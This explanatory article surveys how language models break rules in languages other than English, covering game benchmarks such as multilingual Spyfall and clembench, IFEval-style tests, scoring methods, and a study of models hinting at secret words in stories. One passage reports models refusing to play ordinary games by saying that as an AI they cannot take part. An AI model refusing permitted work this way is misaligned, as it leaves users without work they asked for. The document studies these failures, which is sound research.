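# How language models break task and game rules in languages other than English, and how this is measured

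## What it means to follow rules in another language

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Many of the tasks it is given come with rules, such as keeping a price confidential or replying in a format that other software can read. Rule-following means doing what a task's stated rules require, which is different from doing the task well. A model may follow rules in English but break the same rules in Indonesian or Irish. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens, in part by having models play games.

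*Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) had models play a party game in which every player but one knows a secret word. The remaining player, the spy, tries to work out the word from the others' questions and answers. In one Indonesian game, the secret word was Bika Ambon, a cake. The players who knew it had instructions to be subtle and give no direct hints, but one of them answered a question with, in translation, "Can we meet Bika Ambon in festival places in Java?" This reply is a leak, a statement that explicitly reveals what the rules require the player to hide. The spy, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then guessed Nastar, a different cake, and lost. A table of wins and losses would therefore count this game in favour of the side that broke the rule.

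The rules, the material (the list of cakes) and the required reply can each be "in another language". The prompts that Wibowo and colleagues print are in English, with a slot for the language the player must speak, so the player with the cake apparently read English rules and answered in Indonesian. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, instead translated everything, including the patterns a program uses to recognise a valid move. Failures in the two set-ups may have quite different causes.

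### How a language model plays a game

The text that a model receives is its prompt. The prompt begins with the system message, where whoever runs the application gives instructions that apply to everything after it. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested models on six short games, such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified poker. They used the system message to tell the model to put its final move inside a marked box, where a program could find it.

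Models read and write in tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and some languages need more tokens per word than others. Hakimov and colleagues measured about 1.4 tokens per word for English with almost every model, and about 3.0 for Maltese. In most of their games they also capped replies at 500 tokens per turn, which works out to about 350 words in English and 170 in Maltese. The difference hardly matters for a one-word guess, but it might for a long instruction, because a reply that hits the cap is cut off.

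A model produces text only when prompted, so a game between models needs a program to run it. This program, the game engine, sends each player the rules, prompts it for each move, checks the reply, passes it on and keeps the score. In *clembench*, an early collection of such games, Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) call it the game master.

*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a round of the word game Taboo. The engine first prompts the describer to describe the word "ugly" without using "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive", and to start the reply with "CLUE:". The describer replies, "Something that is not pleasing to the eye, often making a bad impression." The engine removes the tag, sends the guesser a separate prompt with the clue and the rules of guessing, and gets back "GUESS: Eyesore". It then reports the wrong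 guess to the describer and asks for another clue. Both players are the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Using copies of one model for all the roles is called self-play. In the Spyfall games, by contrast, four copies of one model share the secret and another model plays the spy.

There are simpler ways than games to test whether a model follows instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of around 500 prompts that draw on 25 types of "verifiable instructions", such as writing more than 400 words. A program can check whether the reply complies. A program can also check game rules, because the opening prompt states them explicitly and the engine needs only a way to tell whether a move is legal and whether the players reached their goal, not a reference answer. In a game, however, each move depends on the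 ones before. A describer whose partner has just said "eyesore" needs a new clue that takes account of the wrong guess and still avoids the same forbidden words, and a model that kept a rule in its first turn may break it in its third. Changing the secret word also creates a new test that the model is unlikely to have met in its training data.

A weakness of the checking is its strictness. Chalamalasetti and colleagues concede that their engine rejected even slight variations in form, which they preferred to a looser check that would have to interpret what the player meant. People follow such rules easily enough. In a study reported by Schlangen and colleagues, human participants played 10 to 15 episodes of each game (an episode is one complete run, from first prompt to end) and kept the formatting rules in every one. Hakimov and colleagues have no such human baseline for each of their 30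 languages, so nobody can yet say whether the rules are equally easy for people in all of them.

### Kinds of failure

The examples below come from the Spyfall games and from the 2023 version of clembench, except the forbidden word, which is an invented illustration.

| Failure | Example | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking a secret | A player who must hide Bika Ambon names it in an answer | Nothing; play goes on |
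| Unreadable reply | A Taboo describer leaves out the opening "CLUE:" | Aborts the episode |
| Action that does not fit the turn or phase | In a drawing game, GPT-4 sends the instructions for several turns in one reply | Aborts the episode |
| Wrong language | A player writes English in a Chinese game | Nothing; play goes on |
| Forbidden word | A describer whose word is "ugly" writes "unattractive" | Withholds the clue and aborts the episode |

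The last column matters when reading published scores because an engine detects breaches of form immediately, while researchers find leaks and lapses into English only if they reread the transcripts. Penalties are also uneven. In Spyfall, a player's side loses the game if the player replies in an invalid format, but there is no penalty for naming the secret unless the spy makes use of it.

Speaking out of turn is missing from the table because it can hardly happen. The original Spyfall runs in real time, and anyone may make an accusation at any moment. Wibowo and colleagues replaced this with fixed turns so that slow models would not be at a disadvantage. Their engine decides which phase comes next and prompts the players for it, and each phase requires different fields: a question and the name of the player it goes to, an answer, a guess with a level of confidence, or a vote. A model that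 tries to vote during the question phase sends the wrong fields, which makes its reply invalid. GPT-4's trouble with the drawing game in 2023 was of this sort, and in another clembench game models sometimes invented turns that had not come yet. A count of invalid replies therefore combines breaches of turn structure with missing tags and broken punctuation, and someone has to sort them by hand.

The game engine will not catch some breaches. The Bika Ambon reply was a question, at least in translation, when the player was supposed to answer one. The engine accepted it because the form for that phase requires only some text in the answer field.

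A program can check for forbidden words by comparing strings, but someone must first decide what counts as the word. In the Taboo round above, "not pleasing" got past a ban on "displeasing". The 2023 prompt for the same game also ruled out parts and inflected variants of the listed words, and a referee who took that wording literally would have stopped the clue. The question of what counts as the word comes up all the time in Finnish or Hungarian, where a noun takes many endings. Leaks are even harder to detect, because a player can give a secret away without using its name, for instance by translating it, and a string comparison would miss that.

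Using the wrong language is partly a matter of degree. Wibowo and colleagues told every player to speak the target language "at any cost" and then checked the output with language detectors. In the Chinese games, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, switched to English in about 8% of its output, a clear violation. In the Egyptian Arabic games, four of the six models wrote mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. That also violates the instruction, though many Egyptian readers would have little trouble following the text.

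### Poor play, refusal and misunderstanding

A model can follow a game's rules and still play badly. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), a paper on training small models for the clembench games, separates the points a model loses by failing to play from those it loses by playing poorly. In the 2023 drawing game, GPT-3.5 followed the rules more reliably than GPT-4, completing 97.5% of its episodes compared with 77.5%, but its finished drawings scored 60 out of 100, while GPT-4's scored 89.

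The same split appears between languages. In tests that Hakimov and colleagues published in August 2026, GPT-5.4 completed 99.8% of its episodes in Spanish and 98.1% in English, but the completed episodes scored 85.4 for quality in Spanish and 93.6 in English. As far as a single run per language can show, the Spanish deficit lay entirely in how well the model played, which a single combined score would not have revealed.

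Win rates also hide rule-breaking. Cheng and colleagues had two copies of one model play each other, each with the game in a different language. They found that the small Qwen3-4B bluffed with its weakest poker card more than twice as often in some languages as in others. Those bluffs were legal, but a model that made an invalid move and failed to correct it lost at once. A model that often loses in one language may therefore be playing badly, breaking the rules, or both, and only a separate count of invalid moves can show which.

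Spyfall is a borderline case between breaking a rule and playing badly. Wibowo and colleagues state the reply format as a requirement, but they put secrecy under "guidelines" for playing well, and their prompt lists mentioning "patient" when the secret is a hospital as an example of poor strategy. A player who says "patient" seems to have simply played badly. That explanation is much less convincing for a player who names the secret outright, since the guidelines explicitly forbid direct hints and the researchers count only explicit disclosure as a leak. Some of the weaker models did not know Loloh Cemcem, a traditional Indonesian drink, and answered questions about it as though it were fried food. These models misled the spy out of ignorance, without breaking any rule.

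Refusal is easier to define than to detect in the scores. Bhavsar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) note in *How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?* that when a model replies that, as an AI, it cannot take part, it has not produced a valid move, and clembench records only a parsing failure. They considered this fair because nothing in those games could pass for an unsafe request. That argument is weaker for a game built on concealment, and if a model declined more often in one language than in another, its completion rate there would fall for reasons unrelated to format.

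A model may also break rules because it does not know the language well enough to understand them or the conversation. The result may look exactly like disobedience, and the difference may not matter to a user. It matters to someone trying to repair the model, because more training text in the language might fix poor comprehension but do little for a model that understands the rule and breaks it anyway. Transcripts can help somewhat in telling the two apart. The Bika Ambon reply, for example, is a relevant sentence about a real cake, so poor Indonesian is an unlikely explanation. Heavy training in a language also does not guarantee that a model will keep a secret in it. Qwen3-8B, which was trained on a great deal of Chinese, leaked more often in Chinese than in any other language in the study.

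Sometimes the fault lies in the test rather than the model. Hakimov and colleagues found a few combinations of game and language in which almost no episodes finished, and they attribute this to their own parsing rules.

### English-only beginnings

The 2023 tests, including IFEval and the first clembench, were in English. Chalamalasetti and colleagues listed this as a limitation of clembench and hoped to add other languages soon. A year later, Bhavsar and colleagues warned that their games were also only in English, so their findings did not show how the same models would do in other languages. In 2025 the standard clembench prompts were still in English, although the engine's logic does not depend on language and researchers had tried a few games in German and Italian.

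The rules of English games also depend on features of English. Wordle, one of the original clembench games, requires five-letter words, so Hakimov and colleagues had to leave it out for Chinese, which is written in characters rather than letters.

Game benchmarks have only recently covered many languages. The 30-language clembench and a study by Cheng and colleagues both date from August 2026. The study machine-translated 65 games into more than 190 languages but ran experiments in only eight, using translations that native speakers had checked. Multilingual tests of single instructions have existed for longer, but *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which introduces a Chinese and English test for models that also read images, describes most benchmarks with verifiable instructions as English-centric.

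## Testing single instructions in many languages

About a year after IFEval appeared, researchers began to apply its method to other languages. A program can count paragraphs in Hindi as easily as in English, so no Hindi speaker has to read the replies. Other instructions are harder to adapt. Japanese is written without spaces between words, which makes the words harder to count, and Arabic has no capital letters. Much of the work on the benchmarks below went into cases like these.

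### Checking and scoring a constraint

Each item in such a test pairs a prompt with data that the model never sees. The data list a check for every constraint in the prompt, along with the values the check needs, such as the required word or the maximum length. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) keeps this layout from IFEval for its test in 14 Indic languages.

Suppose a prompt asks for a guesthouse advertisement of at most 15 words that includes the word "room". A model replies, "Sure, here is an advertisement: Every room looks onto the lake, and breakfast lasts until noon." The program counts 16 words and finds "room", so the reply meets the second constraint but not the first.

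That is the strict score, which takes the reply as it stands. Loose scoring also tries altered copies of the reply, for instance without its opening line or its formatting marks, and accepts the constraint if any copy satisfies it. Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, define both scores formally. For a reply r, an instruction i and a set T of alterations:

- strict(r, i) = 1 if r satisfies i, and 0 otherwise
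- loose(r, i) = 1 if strict(t(r), i) = 1 for at least one t in T, and 0 otherwise

Without its polite opening, the advertisement has 11 words and passes. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, loose scores were typically 3 to 5 points higher than strict ones.

Researchers then calculate a score per instruction (the share of all constraints kept) or per prompt (the share of prompts in which the model kept every constraint). Under strict scoring, the advertisement scores 50% per instruction and 0% per prompt. The per-prompt score can be much lower because a model that keeps each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy a prompt with three constraints only 73% of the time. On Marco-Bench-MIF, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 85.6% per instruction and 73.6% per prompt, while the much smaller Ministral-8B scored 46.5% and 21.7%.

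Word limits don't work in Japanese if a program counts words by splitting text at spaces. Japanese has no spaces between words, so the program counts a whole sentence as one word, and almost any reply would pass a maximum and fail a minimum. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) dropped word limits from the Japanese part of their test, *M-IFEval*.

Hindi does put spaces between words, but a keyword search can still fail because nouns change form. The word for "room", *kamra*, becomes *kamre* before a word such as "from". A natural Hindi version of the advertisement might begin *har kamre se jheel dikhti hai* ("the lake is visible from every room"), and a program searching for *kamra* would not find it. This problem is rare in English, where the plural "rooms" still contains "room". Hindi sentences also usually end in a vertical stroke instead of a full stop, so Jayakumar and colleagues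 added a software library for Indic scripts to the checks that count words and sentences. This improves the counts but does not by itself fix the keyword search.

Benchmarks also use the same score names for different measures. *MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit between 0 and 1 for some constraints. Its loose score is the average credit, and its strict score counts only full marks, so four results of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 give 50% loose and 25% strict. IndicIFEval's loose score measures something different, so the two can't be meaningfully compared.

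### The main benchmarks

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) was an early extension of IFEval that added two turns to its prompts and translated the result. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included instructions that a program can't check. It broke each instruction into yes/no questions in English, such as whether each section has at most two sentences, and used GPT-4o to answer them for replies in every language. GPT-4o's answers agreed with human judgements 94.7% of the time on average and 92.3% in Swahili, the lowest figure.

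| Benchmark | Languages | Size | Source of the items | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF | 8 | 4,501 three-turn conversations in all | IFEval prompts, extended and translated | Program |
| M-IFEval | French, Japanese, Spanish | 235, 172 and 115 prompts | New prompts, edited by native speakers | Program |
| XIFBench | 6 | 558 instructions per language | English instructions, machine-translated | GPT-4o |
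| Marco-Bench-MIF | 30 | 541 prompts per language | IFEval prompts, translated and partly adapted to local culture | Program |
| MaXIFE | 23 | 795 prompts per language | New English prompts, translated | Program for 32 of 47 constraint types, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the rest |
| IndicIFEval | 14 | About 800 prompts per language | IFEval prompts, translated, and new prompts based on local text | Program |

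To compare languages, a test needs the same items in each. M-IFEval does not have them, so OpenAI's o1 scoring 92.7% on the Spanish prompts and 86.7% on the original English ones does not show that it follows rules better in Spanish.

### Scores of newer and older models

IndicIFEval has the most recent results. Native speakers checked every translation, and 321 prompts passed this check in all 14 languages. The scores below are the percentage of those prompts for which a model followed every constraint, under loose scoring.

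| Model | English | Hindi | Sanskrit | Mean of the 14 Indic languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9 | 88.8 | 70.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 85.0 | 64.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 79.4 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 53.6 | 32.4 | 38.2 |

GPT-5 does worse in Hindi than in English by seven prompts out of 321, which could easily be chance. In Sanskrit the difference is 47 prompts, too large to be easily explained by chance. A model's English score is also a poor guide to its scores in the other languages. GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B score nearly the same in English but almost eight points apart on the Indic average. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have since had successors, so the gap for the best models may now be smaller.

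In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, listed Multi-IF results for 20 models. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, scored 0.806. If this is an average over all languages and turns, it is only slightly above the 0.789 that OpenAI's o1-preview scored in 2024.

The other published scores are for models from 2023 to early 2025 and are mostly out of date. They still show how much scores can differ between languages, and how loosely researchers sometimes summarise their own tables. Zeng and colleagues report a gap of 25 to 35 points between high-resource and low-resource languages, and put Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh at 50 to 60% even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in their results by language, that model scored 80.2% in Nepali and 75.6% in Kazakh, against 84.4% in German. Only Yoruba, at 62.3%, was far behind. Weaker models showed wide gaps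 in all three languages.

He et al. write that all 14 of their models did worse in other languages than in English. But in the first turn, o1-preview scored 0.856 in English and higher in every other language except Russian. This comparison is rough because the English set contains prompts that the other languages lack. Between the first and third turns, all 14 models dropped most in Russian, with o1-preview falling from 0.835 to 0.531. He et al. suggest that non-Latin scripts are harder, but scores in Hindi and Chinese, which also use non-Latin scripts, fell much less. Since models from six companies all showed their largest drop in Russian, a fault in the Russian test items or checks seems at least as likely an explanation.

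In MaXIFE, GPT-4o scored 86.2% in English, 89.6% in Swedish and 39.5% in Quechua. Liu and colleagues warn that their Quechua translations may contain subtle errors. Bad translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68.2% on the same Quechua items. Claude did have a slight advantage, because it judged some of the replies.

XIFBench shows the steepest declines among open-weight models. Qwen 2.5 72B satisfied 90.5% of individual requirements in English but 40.9% in Swahili. It satisfied all the requirements of an instruction in only 10.4% of the Swahili cases, compared with 65.6% for GPT-4o.

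### Constraints that survive a change of language

Models seem to follow format constraints, such as bullet lists or valid JSON (a data format that other software can read), most reliably across languages. The models tested in IndicIFEval followed them well across languages. Li and colleagues found that models followed format and numerical constraints more consistently across six languages than constraints on style or situation, such as an assumed role. However, they had already removed rules on uppercase, alliteration and word count because these depend on the language, so their result applies to format and numerical rules selected to work across languages.

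The evidence on style is mixed. In MaXIFE, models did well on style and tone in all languages but poorly on punctuation and exact repetition, especially in Telugu. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. MaXIFE tested only commercial models, while in XIFBench the losses on style were largest for Qwen 2.5 72B and the small GLM-4-9B, and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly varied between languages. MaXIFE's style rules are also broad, such as a humorous tone. A capable model can probably be funny in most languages it knows, but a weaker one may lose this ability in languages it handles poorly overall.

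Jayakumar and colleagues found that models were good at avoiding a forbidden keyword but much worse at including a required one. They conclude that models have difficulty producing the precise form of a word. However, some of the failures may be correct sentences that use an inflected form of the keyword, like *kamre* above. Inflection would also make a ban easier to keep, because *kamre* does not count as *kamra*. Only someone who reads the language can tell which explanation applies.

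Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi have no capital letters, so the instruction "write everything in capitals" has no meaning in them. Dussolle and colleagues dropped such rules for Japanese. Jayakumar and colleagues kept them by adding "Respond in English" to the prompt, so the item now tests whether a model can follow Hindi instructions in an English reply. The gap between Hindi and English scores was 28 points in this category, compared with 11 to 16 in the others. Some models still replied in Hindi, and others switched to English but did not use capitals. Test designers can also exclude too many languages. Zeng and colleagues name Greek as a script without capitalisation, but Greek has capital letters, as does Russian.

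A rule against commas is simple to check in English, but Chinese and Arabic each have their own comma character. A program that looks only for the English comma would pass a Chinese reply full of commas, so a careless check can raise a score as well as lower it. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a test in six languages that drops the constraints tied to English letters and uses rewritten checks for commas and quotation marks. Liu and colleagues also made their checks recognise Bengali numerals. Languages that use the Latin alphabet can need changes too. For *Merge and Conquer* (2026), a study of models for Basque, Galician and Catalan, researchers had to modify IFEval's code for each language.

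**Letters and scripts.** M-IFEval includes constraints specific to one language, and models from 2024 did poorly on some of them. Averaged over eight models, the success rate was 14.3% for writing Japanese without katakana (the script used for most loanwords) and zero for using "ñ" a given number of times in Spanish. The same models did well at adding accents to French text and using Spanish question marks. Dussolle and colleagues contrast the "ñ" result with high English scores for rules such as using the letter "c" at least 60 times. The comparison is unfair because "exactly five" is harder to satisfy than "at least 60" in any language. Models that process text as tokens also have difficulty with exact letter counts in any language.

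These special rules account for much of the shortfall in Japanese scores. Across all the Japanese prompts, o1 scored 75.7%, but on the constraint types shared with the English test it scored 84.8%, close to its 86.7% in English. The overall score therefore makes o1 look worse at following instructions in Japanese than it is, because most of its trouble was with the Japanese writing system.

The language of the reply can itself be a constraint. On Marco-Bench-MIF, GPT-4o followed such instructions 95.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 58.3%. Given a Chinese prompt for a joke in Swahili only, GPT-4o told it in Chinese. In IndicIFEval, Google's Gemma models often broke this kind of rule harmlessly, by adding a translation in brackets for the reader. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) and *IFMTBench* (2026) also vary the language of the instructions separately.

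### Translated items and items from local text

A translated prompt can be grammatical and still contain a strange instruction. Telling a model to start its response with a certain word may force an ungrammatical sentence in a language with a different word order. Two English keywords may also have the same translation. IFEval has a prompt for a poem containing both "mom" and "mother", and the translation program rendered both as *maan* in Hindi. Jayakumar and colleagues translated the keywords first, put them back into the English prompt and then translated the rest, so that the keywords in the prompt and the check would match. Native speakers still corrected between 5 and 61 keywords per language, out of 200.

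Cultural references are another difficulty. Zeng and colleagues adapted them, for example by replacing Thanksgiving with Diwali for Indian readers, and compared the adapted prompts with plain machine translations in five languages. They state in the abstract that machine-translated data underestimates accuracy by 7 to 22%, but their detailed results are more modest, with minimal differences in Arabic and Chinese. In Yoruba, models averaged 22.1% per prompt on the adapted version and 19.8% on the machine translation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score differed by 7.1 points. Poor machine translation apparently lowers scores, but the size of the effect in most languages is still unclear.

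The second half of IndicIFEval avoids translation. Jayakumar and colleagues picked about 30 characteristic keywords per language from a collection of Indic texts and looked for passages that already met a constraint, such as containing a keyword exactly twice. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a request that the passage could plausibly answer. The constraint is therefore achievable in natural prose, since someone had already met it without being told to. Native speakers removed unclear prompts, including 182 of the 439 in Assamese.

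The results differ from those on the translated half. GPT-5 averaged 75.9%, Llama 3.1 8B 64.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 62.6%. Llama, a small model from 2024, is unlikely to be better at following instructions than Gemini, especially since it scored 38.2% on the translated prompts against Gemini's 90.0%. Gemini may have scored lower here because the keywords are central to the topic, so a long, informative answer is more likely than a short one to use them more than the prescribed two times. Anyone using these items should check the length of the replies before drawing conclusions about the models.

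The local items also have no English version, and each language has its own set, so they cannot show how far a language lags behind English. Measuring that gap still requires the translated prompts, despite their faults. Even a perfect translation rewords the constraint, and *Disentangling Language Roles* cites evidence that changing the wording can shift scores considerably when the requirement stays the same. A gap of a few points between two languages may therefore come from wording alone.

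### Rules in a conversation that reacts

All of these benchmarks except Multi-IF collect one reply per prompt. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such static prompts reveal little about whether a model can recover from an error later in a conversation.

Multi-IF is closer to a conversation. For each later turn, He and colleagues drew a constraint type at random and had Llama 3.1 405B turn it into a request that fitted the earlier ones, such as "make sure your entire response is in English, and in all capital letters". Human checkers removed conversations whose instructions contradicted each other. The tested model answers the first request, then receives each new request together with the conversation so far, so its earlier mistakes may affect later answers. However, the requests were fixed before testing, so they don't change in response to the model's answers.

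Average scores fell with each turn. The score for o1-preview fell from 0.877 to 0.783 and then to 0.707. Part of this decline comes from the scoring. Half of the score depends on following every instruction since the start of the conversation, and these accumulate with each turn, so the score would fall even if a model never dropped an instruction it had followed earlier. But He and colleagues also found that models increasingly dropped such instructions, which is a real failure to keep a rule.

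*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests with a fixed number of turns ignore the user's experience and are prone to saturation, where scores get too high to separate models. Its test instead simulates a user and builds the dialogue as it goes along. Games such as Taboo don't need a simulated user for this, because the other player reacts.

Avoiding a forbidden keyword is the task in these benchmarks most like keeping a secret. Models do it well, but the prompt seldom gives them much reason to use the word. In Spyfall, by contrast, the other players keep asking about what the model has to hide.

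## Measuring whether a model keeps a secret

In Spyfall, the players who know the secret are also trying to find the spy, so anyone who protects the secret with vague answers soon looks like the spy. In an Indonesian game about Binus, a private university known for being expensive, the spy said only that the cost depended on one's perspective, and the other players voted the spy out. A good answer shows the other players that the speaker knows the secret without revealing it to the spy. Naming the secret outright is the most obvious way to fail at this, so leaks are a natural thing to count.

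### The Spyfall games

Wibowo and colleagues ran 9,000 games with five players each. The engine shows everyone a list of 30 places or foods and tells everyone except the spy which one is the secret. In the first five turns, the players question each other in a fixed order, so that each asks once and answers once. Up to five more turns follow. In each, the player who gave the last answer asks any other player a question, then the spy may guess the secret or pass, and finally all players may vote on who the spy is.

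The spy wins the game with a correct guess and loses it with a wrong one. A majority vote against a player also ends the game, and the spy wins if the accused is innocent. The spy also wins if the turns run out. A reply that is not valid JSON immediately forfeits the game for the player's side. The median game ended on turn six, the first turn on which the spy was allowed to guess.

The six models date from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Qwen3-30B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In English they played only with the original game's list of generic places, such as a beach or a hospital. In Indonesian, Chinese and Egyptian Arabic they played with a translation of that list, with 30 local places and with 30 local foods.

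Wibowo and colleagues count leaks only during the questions and answers. The leak rate of a model M is:

leak rate(M) = games in which M leaked ÷ games in which M had to keep the secret × 100

A game counts once, even if the players name the secret several times. The paper does not state how many games each percentage is based on. Splitting the 9,000 games evenly among six models and ten combinations of language and list would give each model 150 games per combination, which is 150 games in English and 450 in each other language. All the published percentages match whole numbers of games with this split. For example, 17.3% is 26 out of 150 games, and 37.1% is 167 out of 450.

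The table shows the leak rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals are calculated from these reconstructed counts with Wilson's method, which also works when the count is zero.

| Model | English | Indonesian | Chinese | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 (12.1–24.2) | 37.1 (32.8–41.7) | 29.6 (25.5–33.9) | 13.6 (10.7–17.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 (0–2.5) | 1.8 (0.9–3.5) | 8.7 (6.4–11.6) | 2.4 (1.4–4.3) |
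| Gemma 3 12B | 0 (0–2.5) | 1.6 (0.8–3.2) | 4.9 (3.3–7.3) | 1.6 (0.8–3.2) |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.7 (0.1–3.7) | 0.4 (0.1–1.6) | 0 (0–0.8) | 0 (0–0.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 (0–2.5) | 0 (0–0.8) | 0 (0–0.8) | 0 (0–0.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 (0–2.5) | 0 (0–0.8) | 0 (0–0.8) | 0 (0–0.8) |

A model that never leaks in 150 games may still have a true leak rate of up to 2.5%, or one game in 40. Neither of the two Gemini models leaked in any of its 1,500 games across the four languages, which puts the upper limit for each at about 0.3%. All these intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they are calculated as if the games were independent. With 30 items on a list, the same item, such as a particular cake or hospital, comes up about five times in 150 games.

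### Language or local content?

Chance does not easily explain how much Llama's leak rates in Indonesian and Chinese, and those of Qwen3-8B and Gemma in Chinese, differ from their rates in English. The other differences are less convincing. All eight of Qwen3-8B's leaks in English and Indonesian occurred in the 450 Indonesian games, but this would happen about one time in ten even if it leaked equally often in both languages. Llama leaked slightly less in Egyptian Arabic than in English, a difference that chance could also produce.

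Even the large differences may come from the local places and foods, which appeared only in the non-English games, rather than from the language. The rules were in English in every game. If Llama leaked at its English rate of 17.3% in games with generic places, those games would account for 26 of its 167 Indonesian leaks. The other 141 would come from the 300 games with local items, a rate of 47%. The published figures are therefore compatible with Indonesian itself having no effect. Wibowo and colleagues also mention leak rates of "up to 48%" for Llama, which is higher than any figure in their table but would make sense as the rate for one of the local lists.

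Local items may be harder to hint at. A model can draw on many facts to hint indirectly at a hospital, but it may have too few facts about a regional cake to give a hint without naming it. Local items can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Egyptian Arabic games had them too, and Llama leaked least there.

Forfeits might explain that low rate, because a game that ends early leaves fewer chances for a leak. In the first five turns, the four players who know the secret make eight statements between them. If a model names the secret in 5% of its statements, about 34% of games will contain a leak by then. If an invalid reply ends each game after two of these statements, only about 10% of games will contain one.

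Llama accounted for 70.5% of the 1,747 forfeits in the study, or about 1,232 games. Spies of all models together forfeited only 458 games, so at least 774 of Llama's forfeits came while it was keeping the secret, more than half of its 1,500 games in that role. Wibowo and colleagues do not break these forfeits down by language, but Llama had its lowest ratings in Egyptian Arabic. Its 13.6% leak rate there may therefore mean that many games ended before anyone had a chance to leak. Early forfeits would affect a leak rate per statement much less than a rate per game.

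The paper's own figures also disagree with one another. The text gives Llama's Indonesian leak rate as 34%, while the table has 37.1%. A more serious problem appears in a second table, which lists how often spies guessed correctly after a leak:

| | English | Indonesian | Chinese | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked games implied by the leak rates | 27 | 184 | 194 | 79 |
| Leaked games in the table of spies' guesses | 125 | 114 | 75 | 25 |

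The lower numbers in three of the languages could be right, since not every leaked game ends with a guess. But there can't be 125 guesses after 27 leaks. The English column also includes six leaked games in which Llama was the spy and another model was keeping the secret. But according to the leak rates, the other five models had a combined total of only one leak in English.

The column headings of the second table may be mixed up. Its Egyptian Arabic column has 25 leaked games and none with Llama as the spy, which would fit the English leak rates well. Wibowo and colleagues have published the game histories, so a recount could show whether they are. It could also compare only the generic places across all four languages, which would remove the effect of local items. But with 150 games per language, it would miss differences for Llama much smaller than ten points.

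Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that some small models leaked more often in the Indonesian and Chinese games as Wibowo and colleagues set them up. The results don't show that the change of language caused the leaks. They are also weak evidence about current models, since the two strongest models in the study never leaked.

### Hints and hidden words

According to the second table, spies guessed correctly in 314 of the 339 games with a leak, or 93%, compared with 53% over all games. In the other 25 games with a leak, the spy had seen the answer but chose something else, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it guessed Nastar instead of Bika Ambon. It may have overlooked the name or taken it for a bluff. Spies' wins are therefore an unreliable way to detect leaks.

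A low leak count is not reliable evidence that the secret was kept, because spies usually worked it out from hints. Only about 3% of the English games contained a leak, but 67% of the spies' guesses in English were correct. Picking at random from the 30 places would be correct about 3% of the time.

A spy's accuracy is only a rough measure of how much the hints reveal, because it also depends on what the spy knows. For Egyptian foods, accuracy was just 24%. The players may have hinted more carefully in those games, but they or the spy may also have known too little about the food. Spies guessed turmus, boiled lupin beans sold as a street snack, correctly only 5% of the time and confused it with quite different snacks.

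In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) studied whether a model hints at a secret word when it isn't playing a game. They gave the model one of 15 English words, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories and chose the one written with a given word as the secret. Random guessing would be right half the time. The second copy also had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word from a single story.

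No story contained its secret word, but when the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about finding a slender stringed instrument and drawing a bow across it. The next table shows how often the reader chose the right story, first after the ordinary secrecy instruction and then after an instruction to avoid everything associated with the word. The last column shows how often the reader named the exact word after the ordinary instruction.

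| Model | Right story, ordinary instruction | Right story, "avoid all associations" | Exact word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

A score far below 50% also means that the stories reveal something about the secret. When told to avoid all associations with "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. Such stories are so unlike the secret that the reader consistently picks the other word. However, readers named the exact word in only 2 of 210 attempts under this stronger instruction, compared with 45 of 210 under the ordinary one.

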